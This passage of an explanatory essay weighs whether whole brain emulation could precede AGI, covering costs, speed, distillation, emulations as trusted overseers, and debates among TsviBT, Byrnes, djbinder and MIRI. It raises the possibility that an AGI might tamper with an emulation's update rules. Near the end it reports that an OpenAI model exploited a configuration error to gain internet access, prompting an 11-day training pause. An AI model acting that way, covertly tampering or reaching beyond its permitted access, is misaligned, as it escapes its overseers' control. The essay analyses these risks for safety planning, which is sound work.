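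Most of that computation would be wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires only about one to five times a second, so no signal arrives between almost all of the updates. A better program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating how it had changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal a second, the computation per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to 100.

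The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, a factor of about 10 to 50, because the neurons themselves still need constant updating and the chips are slow at fetching scattered data. djbinder also doubles the computing estimate to allow for long-term learning, which the original model leaves out, then halves it to account for storing numbers less precisely. The result is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second.

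After these savings, the number of chips needed is the number it takes to hold all the synapses in memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. The costs below assume each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Synapses kept | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 petabytes | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Some of the weakest removed | 2 petabytes | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
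| Most of the weakest removed | 1 petabyte | about 10,000 | $20,000 |

The middle row, djbinder's central estimate, comes to about $350 million a year for one person. It depends on removing weak synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. If some memories depend on those synapses, the cheaper emulation would lose part of the person. The top row may also be too low because, according to the memo's appendix, the variables involved in learning might need more precise storage. That would raise the total to 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 H100 chips. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

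### How fast it could think

The program advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes.

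Using more chips would speed up emulations up to a point, but would cost more. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes emulations that run a thousand times faster than people, at a cost roughly proportional to their speed. It assumes hardware specialised for emulation, so djbinder's limit doesn't rule out such speeds, but somebody would have to design and manufacture that hardware during the takeoff.

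Even five times human speed is far beyond anything demonstrated. djbinder's emulation would run 600 times faster than Fudan University's much simpler simulation, on fewer than one and a half times as many chips. Better chips and software might provide much of that speedup, but nobody has published a test of this kind of program on so many chips.

A speed limit of five times human thought would greatly weaken the case for emulation. The four-year lead in Salamon's example would give an emulated researcher 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Bostrom's six-month lead would give two and a half years instead of 50,000.

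### Why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower

In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The detailed model needs 14,000 times as much computing before any reductions, and 300 to 1,000 times as much after them.

Carlsmith's figure allows about six operations per second for each of 170 trillion synapses. This could be enough if a synapse matters only when a signal arrives, about once a second, and a few operations capture its effect. Updating synapses only when signals arrive brings the detailed model much closer to Carlsmith's figure. Most of the remaining gap comes from the neurons. The model tracks the changing voltage in five compartments of each neuron, which alone takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

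The estimates are also of different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to perform tasks as well as a brain does, using any program that works, whereas an emulation has to perform them the way one particular brain does. A single H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the arithmetic that ordinary AI uses, so if Carlsmith is right, one chip might be fast enough for an AI with human abilities, but it couldn't hold an emulation. djbinder estimates that describing a synapse takes about 100 bits, so a whole brain would take two petabytes. That would fill the memory of more than 25,000 H100s, however little calculation each synapse required.

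### Cheaper copies of an emulation

To reduce the cost much further, developers would have to compress the emulation. They could use distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network might learn quickly if they could train it on the activity of each brain region separately. If they had only the emulation's behaviour, each hour of data would give the network far less to learn from.

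djbinder thinks developers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable price, but doubts that they could capture how the person's beliefs and memories change over years. To learn that, the small network might need examples of the emulation living through those years. On djbinder's figures, the money looks manageable. At five times human speed, a year of the person's life would take 1,752 hours and cost about $70 million. Ten years would cost $700 million, but would also take two years to run, which might be longer than the takeoff. Running ten copies for a year each would be quicker, but wouldn't show how one person changes over a decade.

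A distilled copy would also be harder to trust than a full emulation because, like other imitations, it might behave unpredictably outside its training. In the uploading dialogue, Thiergart had the same worry about AI trained to predict neural activity. Another participant was more hopeful and suggested that the simplest way to fake many human qualities may be to have them, and that experiments could check whether a copy responds for the same reasons as a brain. Developers of a distilled emulation could at least compare it with the full version, by putting both in situations left out of the training and seeing whether they made the same choices.

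Distillation also raises a moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development should avoid both unaligned systems that threaten humanity and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. Distillation makes it hard to avoid both, because the training data would be years of a person's life, lived to produce a cheaper version of that person.

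### Copying trusted people

If emulations arrived after AGI, cheaper minds could already do most of their work. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needs 100 chips. Living people would be cheaper too, since a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and an hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on the emulation's speed. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulations find plenty of work, but he assumes that AI is less than halfway to human ability when they arrive, which can't be true after AGI.

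Running a large number of trusted copies also looks out of reach at first. djbinder uses a forecast that the world's computing power will equal 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of that would run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do about as much thinking as 100 living people, but would cost about $7 billion a year, compared with about $40 million for 100 senior professionals.

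The cost objection isn't very strong for decisions that matter enough to justify almost any price. If a government had to decide within a week whether to release a dangerous AI, it might gladly pay $40,000 an hour to give its most trusted adviser five weeks to think. But the adviser would have to agree to a scan that destroys the brain, and the project would have to scan them long before anyone knew which decisions were coming. djbinder also warns that if the update rules were slightly wrong, the emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane". With the emulation running at five times human speed, developers could observe a year of its life in about ten weeks before relying on it.

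djbinder doubts that even a perfect copy of a good person would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers will have spent far more effort on designing and testing their AI, and can see more of what goes on inside it. The second point is less convincing, since an emulation's developers could record every simulated neuron, although they might not understand what they saw.

A harder problem is that the AGI would have done most of the science behind the emulation. If people trust the AGI, they have less need for an emulated person to supervise it. If they don't, they have to worry that it tampered with the emulation's update rules. They could repeat the important experiments themselves and have people who knew the original person assess the emulation, but that would use up much of the time the AGI had saved.

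### Making an emulation smarter

A more ambitious plan is to gradually make a faithful emulation superintelligent. Supporters hope that it would keep its human values. djbinder points out that even a change in a single gene can measurably affect how people think, and that making someone far more intelligent would be a much bigger change. The effects would probably be harder to understand in a brain than in an AI whose structure engineers had chosen.

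Developers could save the original and return to it if a change went wrong, which they couldn't do with a living person. But testing 1,000 variants at once would take 20 million H100s, half the forecast world total for the end of 2026, and cost almost $1 billion a day. Developers would also have to hold off on improving much better AI in the meantime, which djbinder thinks is unlikely without a global moratorium on AI development.

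### Using an emulation as a reference for human values

Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values to help align other AI. This seems the most realistic use, because it might take only a few emulations and they wouldn't have to compete with AI at ordinary work.

djbinder objects that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people write, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. People also disagree, so one emulation might not represent anyone else. These are good reasons to start with cheaper methods, but an emulation would allow experiments that living people can't take part in. Researchers could restart it from the same saved state, put the same moral problem to it in different words, and see exactly what changed its mind. A hundred one-hour trials would cost about $4 million, though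 the person would have to consent to them.

Supporters might most value learning what people would want after decades of careful reflection, but that experiment would take much longer. At five times human speed, an emulation would take ten years to complete 50 years of reflection. djbinder thinks this would also be the hardest use to check, and no one would have the original person's conclusions to compare with the emulation's.

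## Would brain research bring AGI sooner instead?

Nick Bostrom worries that work towards whole brain emulation will produce neuromorphic AI first. To copy a brain, researchers have to learn how its parts work, and AI developers can use those findings without waiting for the copy. The research would then bring AGI sooner, and possibly a worse kind of AGI, if Eth is right that AI only somewhat like a brain is harder to align than ordinary AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has reportedly also suggested that emulation research could lead to powerful AI well before an emulation existed.

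### Why understanding might come first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, has a more specific version of this worry. He thinks the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including producing the innate drives behind hunger, loneliness and compassion. An engineer who understood only the learning algorithms could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

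Byrnes expects researchers to understand the brain's learning algorithms before they understand the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex is fairly uniform, while those two regions are a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. In addition, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms already work on learning.

In an early online discussion, he guessed that emulation was about 100 years away, but he wouldn't rule out brain-inspired AGI in 20 or 30. By 2023 he thought the two could arrive at almost the same time if someone had already mapped a whole human brain when the learning algorithms became clear. Even then, he saw several reasons emulation might come later. The scan might have missed something essential. The algorithms might run best on chips in a form quite unlike neurons, so someone would have to translate the person's memories. Developers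 could also replace a part they didn't understand with an artificial one, which might be good enough for AGI but wouldn't reproduce the person.

If emulations did come first, Byrnes expects that someone would use the same knowledge to build a brain-like AGI within a couple of years (*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes, 2023).

### The danger of getting halfway

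TsviBT, who wrote the surveys of intelligence enhancement discussed earlier, makes the broadest case against emulation research in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026). TsviBT would welcome a true human emulation, despite its risks, because it would be something close to an aligned AGI, but objects to what researchers would produce before achieving one.

Work on brain emulation would first produce partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes a brain powerful without reproducing a person. A partial emulation doesn't have to speak or think. TsviBT uses the term broadly enough to include a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron and, loosely, the tools and knowledge needed to make a partial emulation.

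A project could avoid this stage only if its results came all at once. TsviBT imagines one that spends 95% of its time building a scanner, with no brain data, and then gets everything at once. In practice, neuroscience results start out expensive and noisy and gradually improve. Researchers can handle small brains before large ones, and fast changes in neurons before slow ones. They would be able to copy a useful piece of cortex some time before they could copy a whole human brain.

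If emulation research solved only some of its problems, AI developers would take the useful pieces, since their job is to find uses for them. TsviBT therefore thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of emulation's problems would be quite bad, and also expects most projects that get anywhere to end up in that range.

The argument comes down to a simple comparison. Let q be the chance that a project finishes an emulation in time to help, B the reduction in risk if it does, and C the added risk from its partial results. The project is worthwhile only if:

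q × B > C

In the earlier example, a one in twenty chance of reducing risk by three percentage points amounted to an expected reduction of 0.15 percentage points. If the partial results raised the risk from AI by more than that, the project would do more harm than good. The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of C, which TsviBT doesn't try to calculate.

Modellers could try to keep C small by leaving learning out. A frozen emulation wouldn't reveal how brains acquire new ideas, but it wouldn't be very useful. TsviBT thinks a human who lasted a minute would be about as helpful as a current language model. The update rules would let an emulation do months of research, but they are also the part that AI developers would most want.

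TsviBT admits to not being a neuroscience expert and to having formed most of these opinions recently. The post also relies on a comparison with AI safety research, which TsviBT thinks has sped up AI without showing how to make it safe. Readers who think safety research has done more good will find the comparison less worrying.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Modellers will never be able to measure everything in a human brain, so they will be tempted to build in what they have measured and use machine learning to train the rest until the whole model performs well. BAAIWorm's developers did this on a small scale when they used a program to adjust the simulated worm's synapses to match recordings.

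TsviBT objects that this makes a model more capable more reliably than it makes it more human-like. It is fairly easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem, but much harder to tell whether it solved the problem as a person would. Training will therefore tend to find parts that work, whether or not they resemble the missing human parts. TsviBT describes a model that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts, because its learning rules aren't human. The reason to expect human values from a model weakens as more of it comes from training.

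AI companies could also learn from the method. They could take the parts of a brain that researchers had managed to copy and train the rest to be useful, without worrying about whether the result was still a person.

One commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* would go much further in this direction. The commenter proposes filming real mice in a laboratory full of sensors, then training a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaves like the real ones. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. "No neuroscience required, strictly speaking," the commenter says. This might produce a good imitation of a mouse, but if someone did the same with a person, the safety case would have all the problems of Centaur and the digital twins.

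This matters more when modellers leave more to training. Shiu's team tuned only one number in their fly model, so nearly everything it does comes from the fly's wiring. A human emulation with millions of trained settings would be much harder to defend. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to avoid that much training by studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. TsviBT replies that their main example, a finding that larger synapses are stronger, covers only one electrical property and none of the changes that take hours or days.

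### Copying without understanding

The objection would be much weaker if people could copy a brain without learning how it works. Byrnes associates the view that they could with Robin Hanson and davidad, though he says he may be misreading them. Researchers would measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, map the connections, and run the result as a program. That program would be a huge list of numbered neurons and their properties. If researchers had understood the brain first, the program would look more like ordinary AI software, with readable learning algorithms and a database of one person's memories.

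Byrnes would much prefer the unreadable version. If it ran a kind and clever person but broke whenever anyone changed it, people could make many copies to work on AI safety but do little else with it. With the readable version, someone could give the cortex ten times as many neurons and replace the person's drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

In a passage Byrnes quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that it is possible because brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else going on in it. Engineers have already made artificial ears and eyes that work on this assumption. But Hanson says only that people will understand brain cells well enough "within a millennium at the most", which doesn't tell us whether that would happen before AGI.

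Byrnes thinks the method fails because neurons are too strange. For example, during breastfeeding, a group of oxytocin neurons fires in synchronised bursts every few minutes. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the bursts emerge from the properties of individual cells, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. The explanation involved dendrites releasing chemicals, whereas textbooks treat dendrites as the parts that receive signals.

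Other neurons respond to events from hours earlier. If an animal eats something new and feels sick a few hours later, it learns to avoid the food, apparently because the taste chemically alters certain neurons for three to eight hours. A researcher who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would get baffling results. People copying a brain would have to discover quirks like these in every type of cell, and when their simulation failed, they wouldn't know which quirk they had missed.

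These examples show that copying without any understanding would be very slow, but not that researchers need a complete theory of intelligence. A copy might also teach them little. Another commenter points out that developers can already see every number inside a language model and still don't know how it works. TsviBT answers that AI companies wouldn't need to understand the copy, because they could enlarge a copied piece of mouse cortex, train it, and see what it could do.

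Emulation's supporters don't usually promise that it can be done without learning how the brain works. Schons argues that people will come to understand neuroscience by building brains in software, and presents this as a reason to do it.

### Maps first, models later

Although Byrnes is worried about brain research, connectomics is among the things he most wants people to fund. A connectome shows what a brain has learned, like the settings of a trained AI, but only indirectly shows how it learned. Neuroscientists have already published a huge number of papers on the cortex, and Byrnes doubts that a complete connectome would add much that an AI developer could use.

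He thinks a map would help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem. By his estimate, researchers carefully characterise about ten of the few thousand groups of neurons there each year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain compassion. Understanding these regions might help people design an AI's goals, but AGI developers are unlikely to do this research on their own because they don't need it to build AGI.

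In an exchange under the 2026 post, Byrnes agreed with TsviBT that a project to build a true human emulation would probably be harmful by default, but they disagreed about brain maps. TsviBT pointed out that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, that human cortex might hold surprises that mouse cortex doesn't, and that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations easier to build. TsviBT also distrusts any promise to trade a little AI progress for a lot of safety, because such promises have turned out badly before. Byrnes called that an overreaction. He thinks the weight given to the harm of speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite", and that people have to judge each project on its merits.

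Timing is a weakness in Byrnes's case. In 2023 he hoped for whole human connectomes in the 2030s. He now talks about a bare-bones one around 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. Researchers might then need years more to make sense of it. By most of the AGI forecasts given earlier, that would be too late.

Bostrom prefers scanning to brain modelling for a similar reason. The dangerous period begins when someone understands the brain's learning algorithms and ends when an emulation works. If researchers still have to scan a human brain when this period begins, AI developers could have ten years or more to use the algorithms. If the scan is already done, they have only as long as it takes to finish the model.

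By this rule, PATHFINDER and E11 Bio's barcodes are good investments, and experiments to find the update rules should wait. Waiting might do little harm if djbinder, who wrote the sceptical memo, is right that nobody can meaningfully solve the update rules without AI close to AGI. But an emulation that could learn would need these rules, so anyone hoping for one before AGI needs the research most likely to help AI developers. Hanson, who worries less about AI, would instead speed up work on the cell models.

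Better brain scanning might help AGI as well as emulation. If a lack of brain data is holding AI developers back, cheaper scans could mainly speed up AGI and make it more brain-like.

### What neuroscience has given AI so far

History suggests that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major advances in AI by how much they owed to neuroscience.

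| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | The neural network itself (1958), convolutional networks for images (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988), attention (2014) |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation (1986), transformers (2017), training on human feedback (2022) |

Even some of the weak cases may overstate neuroscience's contribution. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions, came from psychology and mathematics. Almost a decade later, neuroscientists found that dopamine signals work in a similar way, so the idea reached neuroscience from AI. Claude wrote most of the appendix with this list, and others might sort the advances differently. But it would be hard to sort them in a way that made neuroscience look important to recent progress.

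djbinder uses the record to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation would hasten AGI. The central guess is that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress. The world spends $1–2 billion a year on the relevant kind of neuroscience, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 = about 0.8 days

The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. One label in the memo gives these as days for each year until AGI, but the memo's reasoning implies they are totals. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes the $100 million a smaller share of total spending, and the two effects cancel out.

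By comparison, djbinder expects the same $100 million to shorten the time from AGI to brain emulation by about 0.3 months, or nine days. On these figures, the research helps emulation more than it hastens AGI, though neither effect matters much.

An average acceleration of one day could reflect a small chance of a much larger one, since it is equivalent to a chance of about one in 2,400 of bringing AGI forward by five years. If the real chance were 1%, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. The calculation also treats emulation research as ordinary neuroscience, which TsviBT disputes. TsviBT expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few dangerous partial emulations any time soon, but thinks a project aimed at emulation would have to produce them.

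TsviBT accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far. That is plausible, since nobody has yet had a working piece of human cortex to copy, but it also means that the record can't support TsviBT's prediction. djbinder and TsviBT could both be right, because $100 million is a tiny part of the cost of a human emulation. Most projects of that size might do almost nothing for AI, while a project that came close to success might do a great deal.

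### Companies looking for the brain's algorithms

Flourish, a start-up that TsviBT's post cites as a warning, is trying to use brain research to build AI, not to emulate anyone. It raised $500 million from investors including Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). One of its neuroscientists has said it wants brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm".

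According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays a report in WIRED, Flourish is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, which its researchers regard as the cortex's basic computing units. It hopes to build a full counterpart of the human brain in seven to ten years. It wants to sell a memory system for AI models much sooner. The system is modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, and would let models keep learning while people use them. Flourish is also talking to a large chipmaker about putting its algorithms into phones.

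The memory system is the most relevant part of this plan. Demis Hassabis thinks AI still lacks continuous learning, among other things, and learning is also the biggest gap in brain emulation. Flourish is looking for the same knowledge that emulation researchers need, and plans to sell it long before anyone could use it to copy a person.

People are moving from brain mapping to AI as well. Jacob Vogelstein, who helped launch the Open Connectome Project, now connects Flourish's brain imaging to its modelling team, according to i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI*. Flourish co-founder Joshua Vogelstein recently co-authored a paper that found a fruit fly's neural network to be about ten times as efficient as a transformer, the design behind most language models. That finding would take much more work to turn into a better chatbot, and Flourish hasn't yet shown that its approach works. By djbinder's formula,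 its $500 million would bring AGI about four days sooner. Its investors are betting that studying the brain will speed up AI much more than that, though most start-up investments fail.

Proposals for public-spirited research mix the same aims. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* calls for an institution with at least $1 billion, funded partly by commercial spin-offs, to work on connectomics, the molecular basis of plasticity and whole-brain emulation of cognitive functions. An institution that depends on spin-offs needs something to sell before it finishes a human emulation, and partial emulations are an obvious candidate.

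Spillovers from brain research could also be useful. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation might lead to better brain-computer interfaces, which could help with alignment, though its author doubts that neuroscience will make AI more human-like.

### When the brain has something AI lacks

Some people think partial emulations would make little difference to when AGI arrives, because AI companies are already improving their models quickly without help from neuroscience and could reach AGI that way. TsviBT replies that the case for emulation assumes a human brain can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, anyone who gets close to an emulation must have put some of that ability into a computer, where others could copy it.

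This is a particular problem in the plateau scenario described earlier, which looked best for emulation. In that scenario, emulation arrived in year 10.2 and AGI in year 20. Suppose AI stalled because it couldn't keep learning as brains do, modellers discovered in year 7 how brains do it, and AI developers needed two years to use the discovery. AGI would then arrive in year 9, more than a year before emulation instead of almost ten years after it. Brain research might also end a plateau caused by a shortage of chips or electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirtieth of what a single AI training chip uses, and Flourish hopes to copy that efficiency.

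## Could the order of arrival be coordinated?

People who want human-derived intelligence to arrive before AGI can try to speed it up or to delay AGI. A year gained either way adds a year to the window. Emulation is a tiny field that one rich donor could transform, but delaying AGI for long would mean holding back some of the world's richest companies and at least two governments.

### What money could buy

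Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say this whole group could fit in one workshop room, and they list what funders could buy at each level of spending.

| Budget | Examples of what it could buy |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | Roadmaps, workshops, a catalogue of existing datasets, small prizes |
| $1 million | An organisation to coordinate the field, missing recordings from worms, flies or fish, prototype microscopes |
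| $10 million | Imaging of ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or recordings and scans of 5 to 20 individual insects |
| $100 million | An attempt at an insect-scale emulation, or a first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion | An attempt at a mouse emulation, partial human connectomes, an automated scanning factory |
| $10 billion | An international coalition to work on human emulation, in about a decade or more |

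A donor with $10 billion couldn't start at the bottom of the table, because researchers first need to learn from small brains how much data a model needs and which structures matter. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that the field's ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, the roughly thousandfold step from a mouse brain to a human one would take about 43 years. Going faster would require buying many more machines.

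djbinder, who wrote the sceptical 2026 memo, guesses that emulation now gets a few tens of millions of dollars a year at most. Spending on the scale of AI, in the hundreds of billions, could bring emulation forward significantly, but djbinder doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI.

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues for funding emulation as insurance in case AI progress slows. The argument starts from a forecast by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that AI will either reach AGI within about a decade or slow down sharply because spending can't keep growing so fast. If it slows down, Koene expects AI developers to need new ideas, which may well have to come from the brain. This argument is awkward for people worried about AI, because although a slowdown would give emulation the most time, Koene's reason for funding the research then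 is that it could help build AGI.

### Davidad's crash programme

davidad's plan to upload people before 2040 assumes unlimited funding and depends on an argument about speed. People react quickly, so the signals inside their brains must travel faster still, too fast for chemicals to drift much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else must therefore be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. If this is right, an emulation needs accurate synapses and membranes, including the proteins in them, but can leave out most of the cell's other machinery.

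A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on slower changes. In their list of unanswered questions, the organisers mention that davidad had said the upload might resemble H.M., a patient who couldn't form new memories.

During the dialogue, davidad worked out what the microscopes would cost. His method swells the brain elevenfold in each direction, and one microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres of swollen tissue a second:

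1,400 cm³ × 11³ = about 1.9 cubic metres

1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 6 million microscope-years

Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. At one per square metre, they would fill a building slightly larger than Tesla's Nevada factory. Mass production would probably lower the price. If each doubling of output cut it by 20%, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first.

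The cost depends even more on the kind of microscope. djbinder estimates that a faster design, which nobody has built yet, would need 16,000 microscope-years for one pass, so 1,600 microscopes could finish it in ten years for $280–400 million. davidad preferred the $3 billion X-ray method, but researchers would still have to label membrane proteins in samples from every region of the brain to learn how to infer them from the shapes of cells and synapses.

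The other participants asked davidad what he would do in his first week with $1 billion if he were Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project. He said he would launch several research organisations, each with its own technical problem. Two would try different ways of labelling membrane proteins. Others would build an X-ray beamline for brain imaging, grow organoids, design robotic assembly lines for microscopes, and finish uploading the worm.

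Sandberg agreed that labelling the proteins could stop the plan, but thought the plan was more likely to fail because researchers couldn't connect experiments, scans and simulations into a working cycle. If a simulation didn't match living tissue, the fault could be in the program, the scan, the recording or something nobody had thought to measure. He feared that researchers would endlessly adjust a bad model to fit the data. He suggested practising on an artificial network whose workings are already known. Researchers would turn it into realistic simulated brain tissue, generate fake scans of that tissue and try to recover the original network from them. This would catch many mistakes, but it couldn't reveal a biological process that the researchers had left out of the simulated tissue.

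Thiergart doubted that researchers could work up from small pieces of brain, because some processes may involve the whole brain and a piece cut off from them might behave differently. She also pointed out that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how synapses change. davidad put the chance that glia would be an obstacle at about 30%. More microscopes won't solve these problems, so $1 billion would be better spent first on testing whether the method works in a small animal.

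### Could one closed project do it?

A closed emulation project might keep AI developers from using partial results before anyone had a whole emulation. It could follow other groups' published work without publishing its own findings about learning.

That might be possible for an insect brain, with about $100 million and a modest staff, but it would be much harder for a human brain. The participants in the uploading dialogue imagined an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites, partly because no single city could easily supply 100,000 technicians. A group that large would be unlikely to keep a secret for a decade, and some of its members would probably leave for AI companies, as has already happened in brain mapping.

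Secrecy would also worsen the problem that worried Sandberg, because outside scientists may notice what a project's own staff have missed. If a secret project succeeded, a small group would control the first emulations without anyone else knowing, which would make it easier for them to seize power or mistreat the people they had copied.

A partly closed project is more plausible. It could publish brain maps and scanning tools, which Byrnes and Bostrom consider less dangerous, while restricting what it learned about update rules. It could give outside inspectors full access. But it couldn't stop other laboratories from discovering and publishing the same rules.

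### Halting AI while people get smarter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. He later decided that such an AI wouldn't automatically be good, and MIRI (2024) now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards it.

Nate Soares of MIRI has proposed that researchers stop pursuing de novo AGI and work on emulation or human enhancement instead. One reason he gives is that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to build superintelligence, whereas it would be much clearer whether emulation or enhancement had succeeded. He and Yudkowsky think people aren't currently clever enough to solve alignment and should leave it to smarter humans.

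Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced humans to win a race against the AI companies. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say limited AI might speed up the biological work of making humans smarter. But they think even people well beyond Einstein's level would need years or decades to work on alignment, so they want to shut down the AI companies first. If they are right, a window of two or three years before AGI would be too short to help much, however it came about.

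In reply to MIRI's update, one commenter argued that unenhanced people might solve alignment within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 had ever tried an original approach of their own. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the update, another commenter thought uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so betting on a pause made more sense. MIRI also puts the pause first, so the disagreement is mainly about what people should do with the time a pause would provide.

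Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty to make a halt possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement. Countries would ban AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and monitor training above 10²². People could keep using existing AI. The halt would start before AI could automate AI research and might last for decades.

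The treaty could also stop emulation unless its drafters made an exception. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site, and djbinder's central estimate is that running one emulation would take 20,000 H100s. If inspectors counted an emulation's learning as training, the emulation would reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 to 39 days, based on djbinder's estimates of its computing needs. The draft also restricts research into methods that would make general AI much more capable, and those methods could include the brain's update rules.

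MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft treaty permits narrow AI for scientific discovery and lets its technical body approve some specialised training. AI tools for tracing neurons could therefore keep improving during a halt. Running an emulated person would need a clearer exception. Inspectors would also have to check that the project wasn't using the emulation to develop AI, so the project couldn't be kept secret from the treaty's members.

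### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company tightened security and restarted training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

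OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a leading company can stop training to fix a specific security problem. It is little evidence about whether one would stop for years without knowing when it could restart. It would take about 730 such pauses to cover the 22 years of work in Schons's optimistic forecast for emulation, and each pause would delay AGI by the full 11 days only if OpenAI's rivals stopped as well.

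The United States and China also began to talk more about AI risk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

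Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI would always stay under human control (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Trump told other leaders there, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and said he wouldn't allow anything that stifled the technology, though he also called for care with its "bad elements" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

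None of these commitments limits how capable AI can become. They resemble early steps in MIRI's path to its proposed treaty, which has senior officials communicate directly before any negotiation over training limits. But the later steps would require the kind of international control that Trump has rejected. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, although a crisis could change that quickly. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

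### How long a halt would have to last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These 2025 estimates are for reaching the current frontier, not AGI, so the delay to AGI could be different.

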